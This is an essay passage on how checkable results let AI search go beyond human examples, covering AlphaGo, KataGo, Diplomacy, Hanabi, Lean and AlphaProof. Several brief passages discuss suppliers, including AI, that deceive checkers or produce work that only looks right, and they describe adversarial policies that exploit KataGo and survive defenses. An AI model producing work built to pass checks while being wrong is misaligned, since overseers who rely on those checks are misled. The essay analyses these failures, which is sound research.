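Ranking attempts matters because the formula for search effort assumes that a failed attempt teaches the learner nothing. This is true of a six-digit combination lock. Each guess takes only a moment to check, but there are a million combinations, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the next one. If the lock clicked whenever a digit was right, 60 tries would always be enough. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) only mark answers right or wrong, but that averaging over many problems gives a graded score.

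Wei's evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei also notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular. The record therefore contains few of the tasks that would show whether AI does worse without a good check. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". A solution to a 3-SAT puzzle with 10,000 variables can be trivial to check even when no known method can find one.

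The law is most convincing for searches that need to succeed only once. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Each proposed packing is quick to measure, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon counts as progress. The system doesn't need to do well on other problems afterward, so the packing's score is sufficient evidence.

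People can pay to create a check where none exists. Reviewing one answer to a competition mathematics problem might take an expert an hour. If the expert instead spends that hour writing down the correct answer, a program can compare any number of attempts with it. A $50 answer key used for 10,000 attempts costs half a cent per attempt, so the $500,000 search above again costs a few hundred dollars. Test cases do the same for some programming problems. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers but not all.

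An answer key also requires somebody to know the answer already. It can justify a learner in reaching that answer by a method its teachers would never have used, but it cannot show that the learner is right and the key is wrong. The packing problem does not have this limit, because the check measures the proposed hexagon and nobody needs to know the best one.

### Whether checking is easier in general

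For some tasks, checking is no easier than doing. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the sum is to add them again. For other tasks, checking is much harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued from the *halting problem* that checking is not always easier than finding. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. One that prints a single word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. So it can be easy to produce an object with a certain property even when no method can check for that property in every case.

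The usual reply is that whoever supplies the program should also supply a proof that it halts, since they chose the program and presumably have some reason to think it does. If the buyer can't follow the proof, they can send the program back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the supplier also provides the two primes as a certificate, a computer can confirm this almost at once.

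I think the reply succeeds against the halting argument as stated, because the checker no longer has to judge every possible program, only the ones that arrive with usable evidence. Rejecting a good program because its proof is too difficult is a false negative, and it leads to another attempt. The reply gives less protection against a supplier who is trying to deceive the buyer, or who has been selected for producing things that look right. The danger then is that the buyer understands an attempt, or seems to, and wrongly accepts it.

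How much checking a claim needs also depends on how many inputs it covers. Running a program once is enough to check that it gives the right result for the input 7. A single failure refutes the claim that the program never gives a wrong result, but successful tests prove that claim only if they cover every possible input. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸. If it fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

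3-SAT has the same asymmetry. One guest list that works proves that the host's conditions are compatible, but "no guest list works" is a claim about all 2⁵⁰ lists, and no known form of short certificate covers every such claim. Similarly, a security hole in software is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but it is very hard to confirm that none remain. Having one AI system search for holes in another's code therefore helps, but finding none is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

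When work is hard to check, people often restrict what they will accept. A program that has no loops and never calls itself must halt, so a buyer who accepts only such programs can confirm that each one halts on every input by reading the code. Many websites let visitors format comments with a few simple symbols but don't accept arbitrary web code, so they don't have to decide whether each piece of code is harmless. Such rules also exclude good work that doesn't fit them.

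Wentworth later described the ease of checking as the main difference between his views and those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that Christiano considers solutions generally easy to verify, which would make it reasonable to delegate most work, including alignment research, to AI systems. Wentworth disagrees, and uses household goods such as a desk, a refrigerator or a water bottle as examples. He expects that close research on almost any of them would reveal flaws that make the owner's life worse and that the owner would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

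A commenter on the post had the opposite experience, finding that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features. They added that buying a product can be a good decision even if a much longer investigation would have found a better one. When a different commenter asked for questions that the two views would answer differently, Wentworth said that his view is very testable but that testing it takes a lot of work, partly because it means researching many different things in depth. Neither side has offered more than personal impressions of how common hidden flaws are.

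The goods do illustrate a problem that a proof from the supplier would not solve. Wentworth says he could not state precisely what would make a refrigerator the best one for him, so he could not tell whether a proof that one was best rested on the right assumptions. He says much the same about hiring someone to write part of an app. Tools can prove properties of code, but expressing what he wants in their language would take at least as much work as writing the code. Another commenter answered that choosing a refrigerator is not a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory, because it isn't a precisely stated problem.

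That answer explains why results about NP don't settle the dispute. They apply when the specification is given, and they compare the work of finding a solution with the work of checking it. Wentworth is mostly describing cases in which people cannot write the specification or do not know which of a product's properties to examine. Delegation can still work in such cases if mistakes are tolerable and people notice them in time to correct them. A buyer can replace a disappointing water bottle, but some of the alignment work Wentworth has in mind might not allow a second try.

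### When people do the checking

Software development in 2026 shows what happens when the effort of producing work falls much faster than the effort of checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure was merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it.

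The researchers collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.5 times, to AI itself. Developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

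The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so pull requests per reviewer about doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

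On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before. Pull requests that the company labeled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones.

The company could not sustain its old v in the cost formula for three times as many attempts, so it used fewer human checks and had AI reviewers do the rest. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many faults the AI reviewers miss, which He and colleagues did not measure. Lu and colleagues found that capable models tend to accept wrong answers from closely related models, which is a reason for caution when AI tools review code that AI tools wrote.

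The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favorable case because it had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. In its older code, the gain in output was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

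## Game outcomes, in Go and in games with human partners

Board games avoid the shortage of reviewers that the software company faced. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control the larger area. A computer can apply the rules and determine the winner almost instantly, so a program can check as many finished games as its developers can run.

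As in other long tasks, however, the final result doesn't show which choices led to it. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can play out every continuation to see which move was best. Go programs needed a way to turn final results into evidence about individual moves.

### How AlphaGo combined human moves with game results

AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, began by imitating human experts. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. The network gave a probability to every legal move in a position. On positions it had not seen, its most probable move matched the expert's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

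The developers then copied this network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the end of the game. After a win, training made every move the network had chosen more probable, and after a loss, less probable. This method is crude because it also reinforces the blunders in a won game. But a good move is more likely than a blunder to come from a won game, so the errors tend to average out over many games.

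The reinforced network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without searching ahead, while Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move. An earlier network that learned only from expert moves won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The developers next built a *value network*, which estimates from a position alone who will win. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorized the games instead of learning to evaluate positions, because neighboring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The developers then had the reinforced network play 30 million games against itself and trained a new value network on one position from each game. Its error was 0.226 on the training positions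 and 0.234 on new ones, which suggested that it was not relying on memory.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a *tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the *prior*, the probability a network gave the move before any search. The bonus u favors moves with a high prior, but it shrinks as N grows. To score a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one game played to the end by a small, fast network, also trained on human moves. After the search, it played the move it had simulated most often.

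AlphaGo played better with priors from the imitation network than with priors from the stronger reinforced network. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search needs several candidates to compare. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the reinforced network's games than on the imitation network's. In AlphaGo, then, human examples mostly determined which moves the search tried first, and game results mostly determined how it evaluated them.

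On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. In an informal game, Fan Hui answered one of AlphaGo's moves, but said in his commentary afterward that he preferred the reply AlphaGo's search had predicted.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised nearly everyone. Google put the chance of a human player choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui says on Google Arts & Culture that it "goes against all conventional teaching".

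The search formula explains how AlphaGo could choose a move with such a low probability under its own imitation network. If every move looks equally good at first, the search divides its simulations roughly in proportion to the priors, so a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets its first simulation after about 10,000 others. By then, a conventional move with a prior of 40% has had about 4,000.

Suppose that simulations through the unusual move average 0.1 higher than those through the conventional move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If the bonus takes its usual form, u = c · P · √(all simulations) / (1 + N), with c = 1, the conventional move's bonus has fallen to about 0.01, too small to make up the difference. As long as the 0.1 lead lasts, nearly every further simulation goes through the unusual move. After about 4,000 more, it becomes the most simulated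 move and AlphaGo plays it. A low prior delays a departure but doesn't prevent it if the search runs long enough and keeps finding good results.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the high value came mainly from self-play, since the fast network had learned from human moves. She also points out that AlphaGo might not have found the move, because its training and search both involved chance and she found nothing in the 2016 paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move.

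AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone from move 37 was in exactly the right position to win it. But a single win can't separate the contribution of one move from the rest, and AlphaGo might well have won with a conventional move, since it won three of the other four games without move 37. The search was better evidence than the win because it compared the move with its alternatives, using estimates that developers had fitted to the results of a very large number of games.

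Those estimates could be wrong. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol's 78th move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google's figures, and he went on to win. One plausible explanation is that AlphaGo's search had spent little effort on replies that people rarely play. The prior that let it skip thousands of bad moves could also make it overlook a good one, especially one available to its opponent.

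### AlphaGo Zero and its human-trained twin

In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and knew little beyond the rules. One network produced both the move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the result, v. Its training repeated four steps:

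1. In each position of a game against itself, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the current network. The share of simulations that went through each move gave a new set of probabilities, π.
2. It chose a move using π and continued until the game ended.
3. The rules determined the winner, recorded as z = +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Training adjusted the network so that p came closer to π and v came closer to z, and the improved network guided later searches.

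The number that training reduced was

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over all legal moves a. Suppose the player to move goes on to win, so z = 1. The first term is then 0.64 if the network's estimate was 0.2, and 0.16 if it was 0.6. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. If the search divides its simulations 80 to 20 between two moves, this term is about 0.69 when the network gives them equal probability and about 0.50 when it matches the search exactly. The last term discourages large values of the network's internal settings, θ, which helps prevent memorization.

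The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates the search. The search usually picks stronger moves than the network alone because it looks ahead, so each round gives the network slightly better moves to imitate. By Kakade and Langford's lemma, changes of this kind improve a policy when the estimated advantages are right, and the final game results keep correcting those estimates.

The program also had to try moves to which its network gave a low probability. At the start of each search, the developers mixed random noise into these probabilities, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any legal move. If a move turned out badly, the search dropped it. A bad departure wasted a little computation but affected nobody else, because the program was playing against itself.

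Random play was a workable starting point in Go, unlike in Kakade and Langford's row of 50 states, because every game between two random players still has a winner. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the learner keeps winning some games and losing others, and can learn from both.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, under the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match. It used 4 of Google's specialized AI chips, while the older program used 48.

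To measure the value of the human games, the developers trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. But the self-taught program defeated it within the first 24 hours of training.

Silver and colleagues found in 2016 that small gains in predicting human moves produced large gains in playing strength. That relationship did not hold in the comparison with the twin, where the weaker program agreed with professionals more often. Among programs that copy people, those that predict human moves better usually play better. But a program that plays better than its teachers must sometimes choose different moves, and each one lowers its prediction score.

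AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew, including standard corner sequences (*joseki*), and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not seen. Beginners learn early about *ladders*, chains of forced captures that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Its results support both following human play and departing from it, since they confirmed a good deal of traditional teaching and overturned some of it.

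A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had started from human games, by 89 games to 11. The results show that human examples were unnecessary in Go. They gave a learner a head start of hours, and it could learn everything else from the rules. The win over Master doesn't prove that human examples did lasting harm, because Master also used hand-designed board features.

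Search affected playing strength more than the head start did. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games, the 40-day version had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, playing only the network's most probable move, it had a rating of 3,055, a little below the program that had beaten Fan Hui. Even after training on millions of checked games, the policy was much less reliable without a search to test each choice.

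### What people learned from the programs

When a learner wins by departing from human play, the humans it learned from can change how they play. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice.

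Professional Go players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore.

The timing fits, because the first open AI program for Go became available to players in February 2017, and professionals soon trained with such programs. However, the measure of quality favors players who copy programs, since someone who memorizes an engine's opening will score well for those moves without understanding them. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who replicate a program's moves every day instead of developing their own style. It reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches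 the AI's choice more than 37% of the time.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested understanding more directly with a chess experiment in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess, for patterns that corresponded to strategic concepts. They kept the ones that were unlike what appears in human games and that another network could learn from examples.

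Four leading grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better after studying. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the gain could come from practice. The improvement is still stronger evidence of learning than agreement with an engine's moves, because the players had to apply the concepts to positions they had not studied.

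Shin Jin-seo used this kind of study in July 2026, in a three-game match against KataGo, an open-source program that is far stronger than any person. He had a *two-stone handicap*, meaning he placed two stones before KataGo's first move. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, valued this start at about 18 points. Shin Jin-seo lost the first game and won the next two, the third by 11.5 points.

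In the second game the players entered a long and complicated corner sequence. According to Morse, KataGo evaluated it as a hard fight for a human opponent, but Shin Jin-seo had memorized the right answers from KataGo. The program had no information that its opponent might have studied its play.

Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo shows how much a person can gain from a program, but not that people have caught up with programs. Besides the two-stone handicap, KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move while Shin had five hours for the game, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. Morse adds that the organizers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. Another top program beats professionals about 90% of the time in casual online games with the same handicap.

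### What a record against oneself leaves untested

In *self-play*, a program trains on games against itself or its earlier versions. The outcome of each game is certain, but the opponents are all closely related to the learner, so a program can keep beating its earlier versions without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a version that always plays rock loses to a new one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to rock.

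AlphaGo's developers reduced this risk by choosing each opponent at random from a pool of earlier versions. Theory also gives a reason to expect self-play to work in Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the players take each side equally often. If self-play reached that strategy, the program's record against itself would justify confidence against every opponent. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and training visits only a tiny fraction of them.

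In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for gaps in KataGo's training. They trained an attacking program by rewarding it for wins against a fixed copy of KataGo. AlphaGo's search assumes that the opponent plays as AlphaGo would. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attacker learned moves that worked against that opponent.

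*Champion Model Is No Go* explains that an early version of the attack tricked KataGo into deciding too early that it had won, which ended the game. The attacker had left a few weak stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would agree that these stones were lost and remove them, but the scoring rules that computers use count stones still on the board, so the attacker won. AlphaGo Zero trained under rules of this kind because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled.

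KataGo's mistake made that a real defeat under the computer rules, but under the rules as people apply them it had won easily. The later attack wins under both sets of rules. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo running with enough search to be superhuman.

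The attacker beats KataGo, but amateurs whom KataGo beats can beat the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attacker's method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

KataGo's failure differs from the checker errors in the odds rule. The rules gave the correct winner in all its training games, but the results covered too few positions of this kind to correct the network's estimate of them. Its departures from human habit in ordinary positions still have strong support, because it keeps winning from them against strong opponents, but its estimate of a ring of stones has no such support. A human opponent who counts the empty points next to the ring can see that it is in danger.

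An average win rate makes a learner's rare weaknesses hard to notice. If the learner always misjudges a type of position that occurs in one self-play game in a million, its win rate barely changes, but an opponent who knows of the weakness can bring about such a position in nearly every game.

A natural response is to train on the attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defenses:

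- training KataGo on positions of this kind that people had constructed by hand;
- alternating between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it;
- replacing the network with one of a different design.

Some of these defenses worked against the existing attacks, but none worked against a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so training against some examples of the weakness had not removed it. The failure also appeared with a different network design, so a quirk of KataGo's original network probably does not explain it.

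According to Morse, KataGo's contributors continue to look for positions that it misjudges and add them to its training. Each repair rests on checked results but covers only the mistakes that somebody has found. Go suits this work unusually well because the rules are exact, the result is certain, and a program can replay a losing position as often as its developers like.

### When the other players are partners

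Self-play has a different weakness in games that reward cooperation. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A learner that has practiced only with copies of itself may adopt either rule, and a perfect record in practice doesn't show that it would be unsafe in a country that uses the other.

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. No player is strong enough to win alone at the start, so players support one another's attacks and later break their alliances. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, where players can communicate only through their moves. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn.

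In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA with no human games. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the theory for Go applies because one player's gain is the other's loss. They also trained DORA from scratch on the full seven-player game, where it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human data. They took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several stable ways to play, and concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman results in the full game.

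The win is as easy to check in the seven-player game as in the two-player one, so a better checker would not have helped. A move that asks for an ally's support is good only if the ally understands it and responds. DORA's results showed how well such moves worked among copies of DORA, but they lacked the evidence that human games contain about how people react.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used that evidence in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained a policy to imitate human players. During planning and self-play, their method then rewarded an agent for good results but charged it for moving away from the imitation policy. In its simplest form, the agent chooses an action a with

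probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that the imitation policy gives to action a, and Q(a) is the expected score of a. This is the same rule as the gentle update in the opening section, with λ in place of β, except that the human probabilities stay in the formula throughout instead of only setting the starting point.

The number λ determines how much a departure from human play must raise the agent's expected score. Suppose people choose a conventional order 60% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time, a ratio of 60 to 1. The agent will prefer the unusual order only if its expected score is higher by more than λ · ln 60, or about 4.1λ. The improvement must exceed about 0.04 when λ = 0.01 and about 0.41 when λ = 0.1, which is a large difference when a full victory scores 1. Some developers use a similar penalty to keep language models close to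 human text.

People differ in how closely they follow convention, so the researchers let λ vary among players. This gave their agents, called Diplodocus, a model of human play and a policy that responded well to it. The agents entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants ranging from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus each had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating.

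Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they take turns giving hints from a limited supply, discarding, or playing cards. They try to play the cards of each of five colors in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A hint may mention only a color or a number, so skilled players agree on additional meanings. For example, they might agree that a red hint means the partner should play their newest card.

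Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program that practices with itself will settle on one of the nine and always earn 1.0. Two programs trained separately may settle on different levers, so they will match only one time in nine and average about 0.11. The lever worth 0.9 is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

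Other-Play changes the training to find that kind of answer. Ordinary self-play looks for a pair of policies that maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the two play together. Other-Play instead maximizes

E over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping the levers that pay 1.0 or exchanging the colors in Hanabi. If red means "play your newest card" to one partner, the other may see that hint as blue. The convention fails in practice, so training favors conventions that do not depend on arbitrary labels.

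The Hanabi results distinguish skill at the game from habits shared with particular partners. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners. When agents from separate runs of the same method, started from different random numbers, played together, the average fell to about 2.5. Other-Play agents did about as well as self-play agents with their own partners, and scored about 15 with unfamiliar ones. Also training them to predict their own cards raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 22.

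The researchers also paired agents with 20 people. Their Other-Play agent averaged about 15.8, compared with about 9.2 for a leading self-play agent. They call this result preliminary, and it is well below the Other-Play agent's score with other agents. Other-Play removes conventions that are arbitrary under the game's known symmetries, but it doesn't teach the agent the conventions people use.

A self-play score of 24 in Hanabi and AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 record in Go are both correct results, but the Go result is a better reason to depart from human play. A Go position is won or lost whatever the opponent expects, while the value of a Hanabi hint depends on how the partner interprets it. When the partner is human, a move's low likelihood under human play is evidence that the partner may not understand it. A checked result can outweigh that evidence only if the games behind it included people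 or a good model of them.

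## Proof checkers

The truth of a theorem, like the result of a Go game, does not depend on how a partner interprets it. If every step of a proof follows from earlier steps, the conclusion holds even if experts find the argument bizarre. But a specialist may need months to check the steps of a long proof and can still miss a mistake.

A *proof assistant* is a program that mechanically checks the steps of a proof. Much of the AI work on proofs uses one called Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed Lean's first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

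### How Lean checks a proof

Someone who wants to prove a theorem in Lean writes a *formal statement*, which expresses the theorem in a language with exact rules, and a *proof object*, which records the argument in the same language. A small program, the *kernel*, then checks that the object proves the statement. This theorem says that if two claims are both true, they are also both true in the other order:

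```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. Here p and q stand for any two claims, ∧ means "and", and h is the assumption that p and q both hold. The claim to prove, q ∧ p, comes just before the `:=`. The second line is the proof object. `h.left` is the part of the assumption that establishes p, `h.right` is the part that establishes q, and `And.intro` joins a proof of one claim to a proof of another.

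The kernel works out what the second line proves. `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p, so joining them in that order proves q ∧ p, which matches the statement. Joining them in the other order would prove p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject that proof because it doesn't match the statement.

For longer theorems, people rarely write the proof object by hand. They use *tactics*, commands that run small programs to build parts of it, or they have a language model write the tactics. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare the proof object to a cryptographic certificate. Nobody has to trust the tactics, the model or the author, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, contains more than 266,000 theorems by 772 contributors.

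A proof can also cover more cases than any test could. Freer and Subramanian give the example of a program that reads a list of decisions, each "allow" or "deny", and must refuse access if "deny" appears anywhere. The list can be of any length, so no set of tests covers every list. The proof instead looks at what comes before the "deny":

- If nothing comes before it, the program reads "deny" first and refuses access.
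- If something does, the program looks at the first entry. If that is "deny", it refuses access. If it is "allow", the program moves on to a list that is one entry shorter, where the claim already holds.

The kernel can check this argument in a moment. Amazon uses the same method for Cedar, its access-control language, and has found four bugs that testing missed.

Every proof rests on *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, and a command lists the ones a given theorem uses. The list also shows whether the proof has a gap. Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing step so that they can continue working, and a reader who doesn't check the list may mistake an unfinished proof for a complete one.

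Lean's design gives a reason to believe that its false-positive rate is extremely low, which testing alone can't do. A language model judging proofs may accept a plausible mistake, but a mistaken step breaks one of the rules that Lean's kernel checks, however plausible it looks. If the kernel has no bugs, its acceptance of a proof is close to conclusive evidence for the formal statement, even when the proof's author is usually wrong.

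### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, was trained in the same sequence as AlphaGo. It learned first from human proofs and then from the results of checking its proofs in Lean.

The developers began with a language model trained on a large amount of code and mathematical text. They trained it further on human-written proofs from Mathlib to predict the next tactic. The situation was the list of claims still to prove, the action was a tactic, and the demonstrators were Mathlib's contributors.

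The system then needed problems to practice on, and people had written too few in Lean. A Go program can generate as many positions as it needs through self-play, but mathematics has no equivalent. DeepMind therefore trained another model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced millions of formal statements. Some translations changed the meaning of the problem, but they were still useful for practice because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the translated statement, and Lean could check either result. A mistranslation would mislead only someone who took the proof as an answer to the original problem.

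AlphaProof searched for proofs much as AlphaGo Zero searched for moves. Its network suggested tactics and estimated how much work remained. Lean ran each tactic and returned either an error or the claims still to prove, and the search put more effort into the promising tactics. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split one claim into several. For example, to prove that a number is divisible by 6, one can prove that it is divisible by 2 and by 3. The search has to prove every part, so a tactic that splits a claim is only as promising as the hardest part.

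When the search found a proof that Lean accepted, training made the tactics in it more probable, and the improved network guided later searches. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained after seeing the question. It generated a very large number of variants, such as special cases and related claims, and practiced on them before returning to the original.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the solutions did not depend on the automatic translator. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five of about 600 contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof took up to three days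 on a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

That score was impressive, but dozens of students did better. Checking proofs in Lean let AlphaProof go beyond the proofs it had copied, though only to the level of good human contestants.

### Proofs that nobody had found before

By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, each with a Lean version. It put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each solution would have cost closer to $20,000, which would still be cheap.

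On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. OpenAI proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI also produced a complete version of the proof in Lean.

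Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described related results with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which built on a research program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Lean can't resolve this dispute, because it checks only whether a proof is valid. Human mathematicians had found a promising approach, and the AI system finished a proof that nobody had completed. This is stronger evidence that the system surpassed people at carrying out a difficult argument than at choosing an approach.

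In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, according to mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

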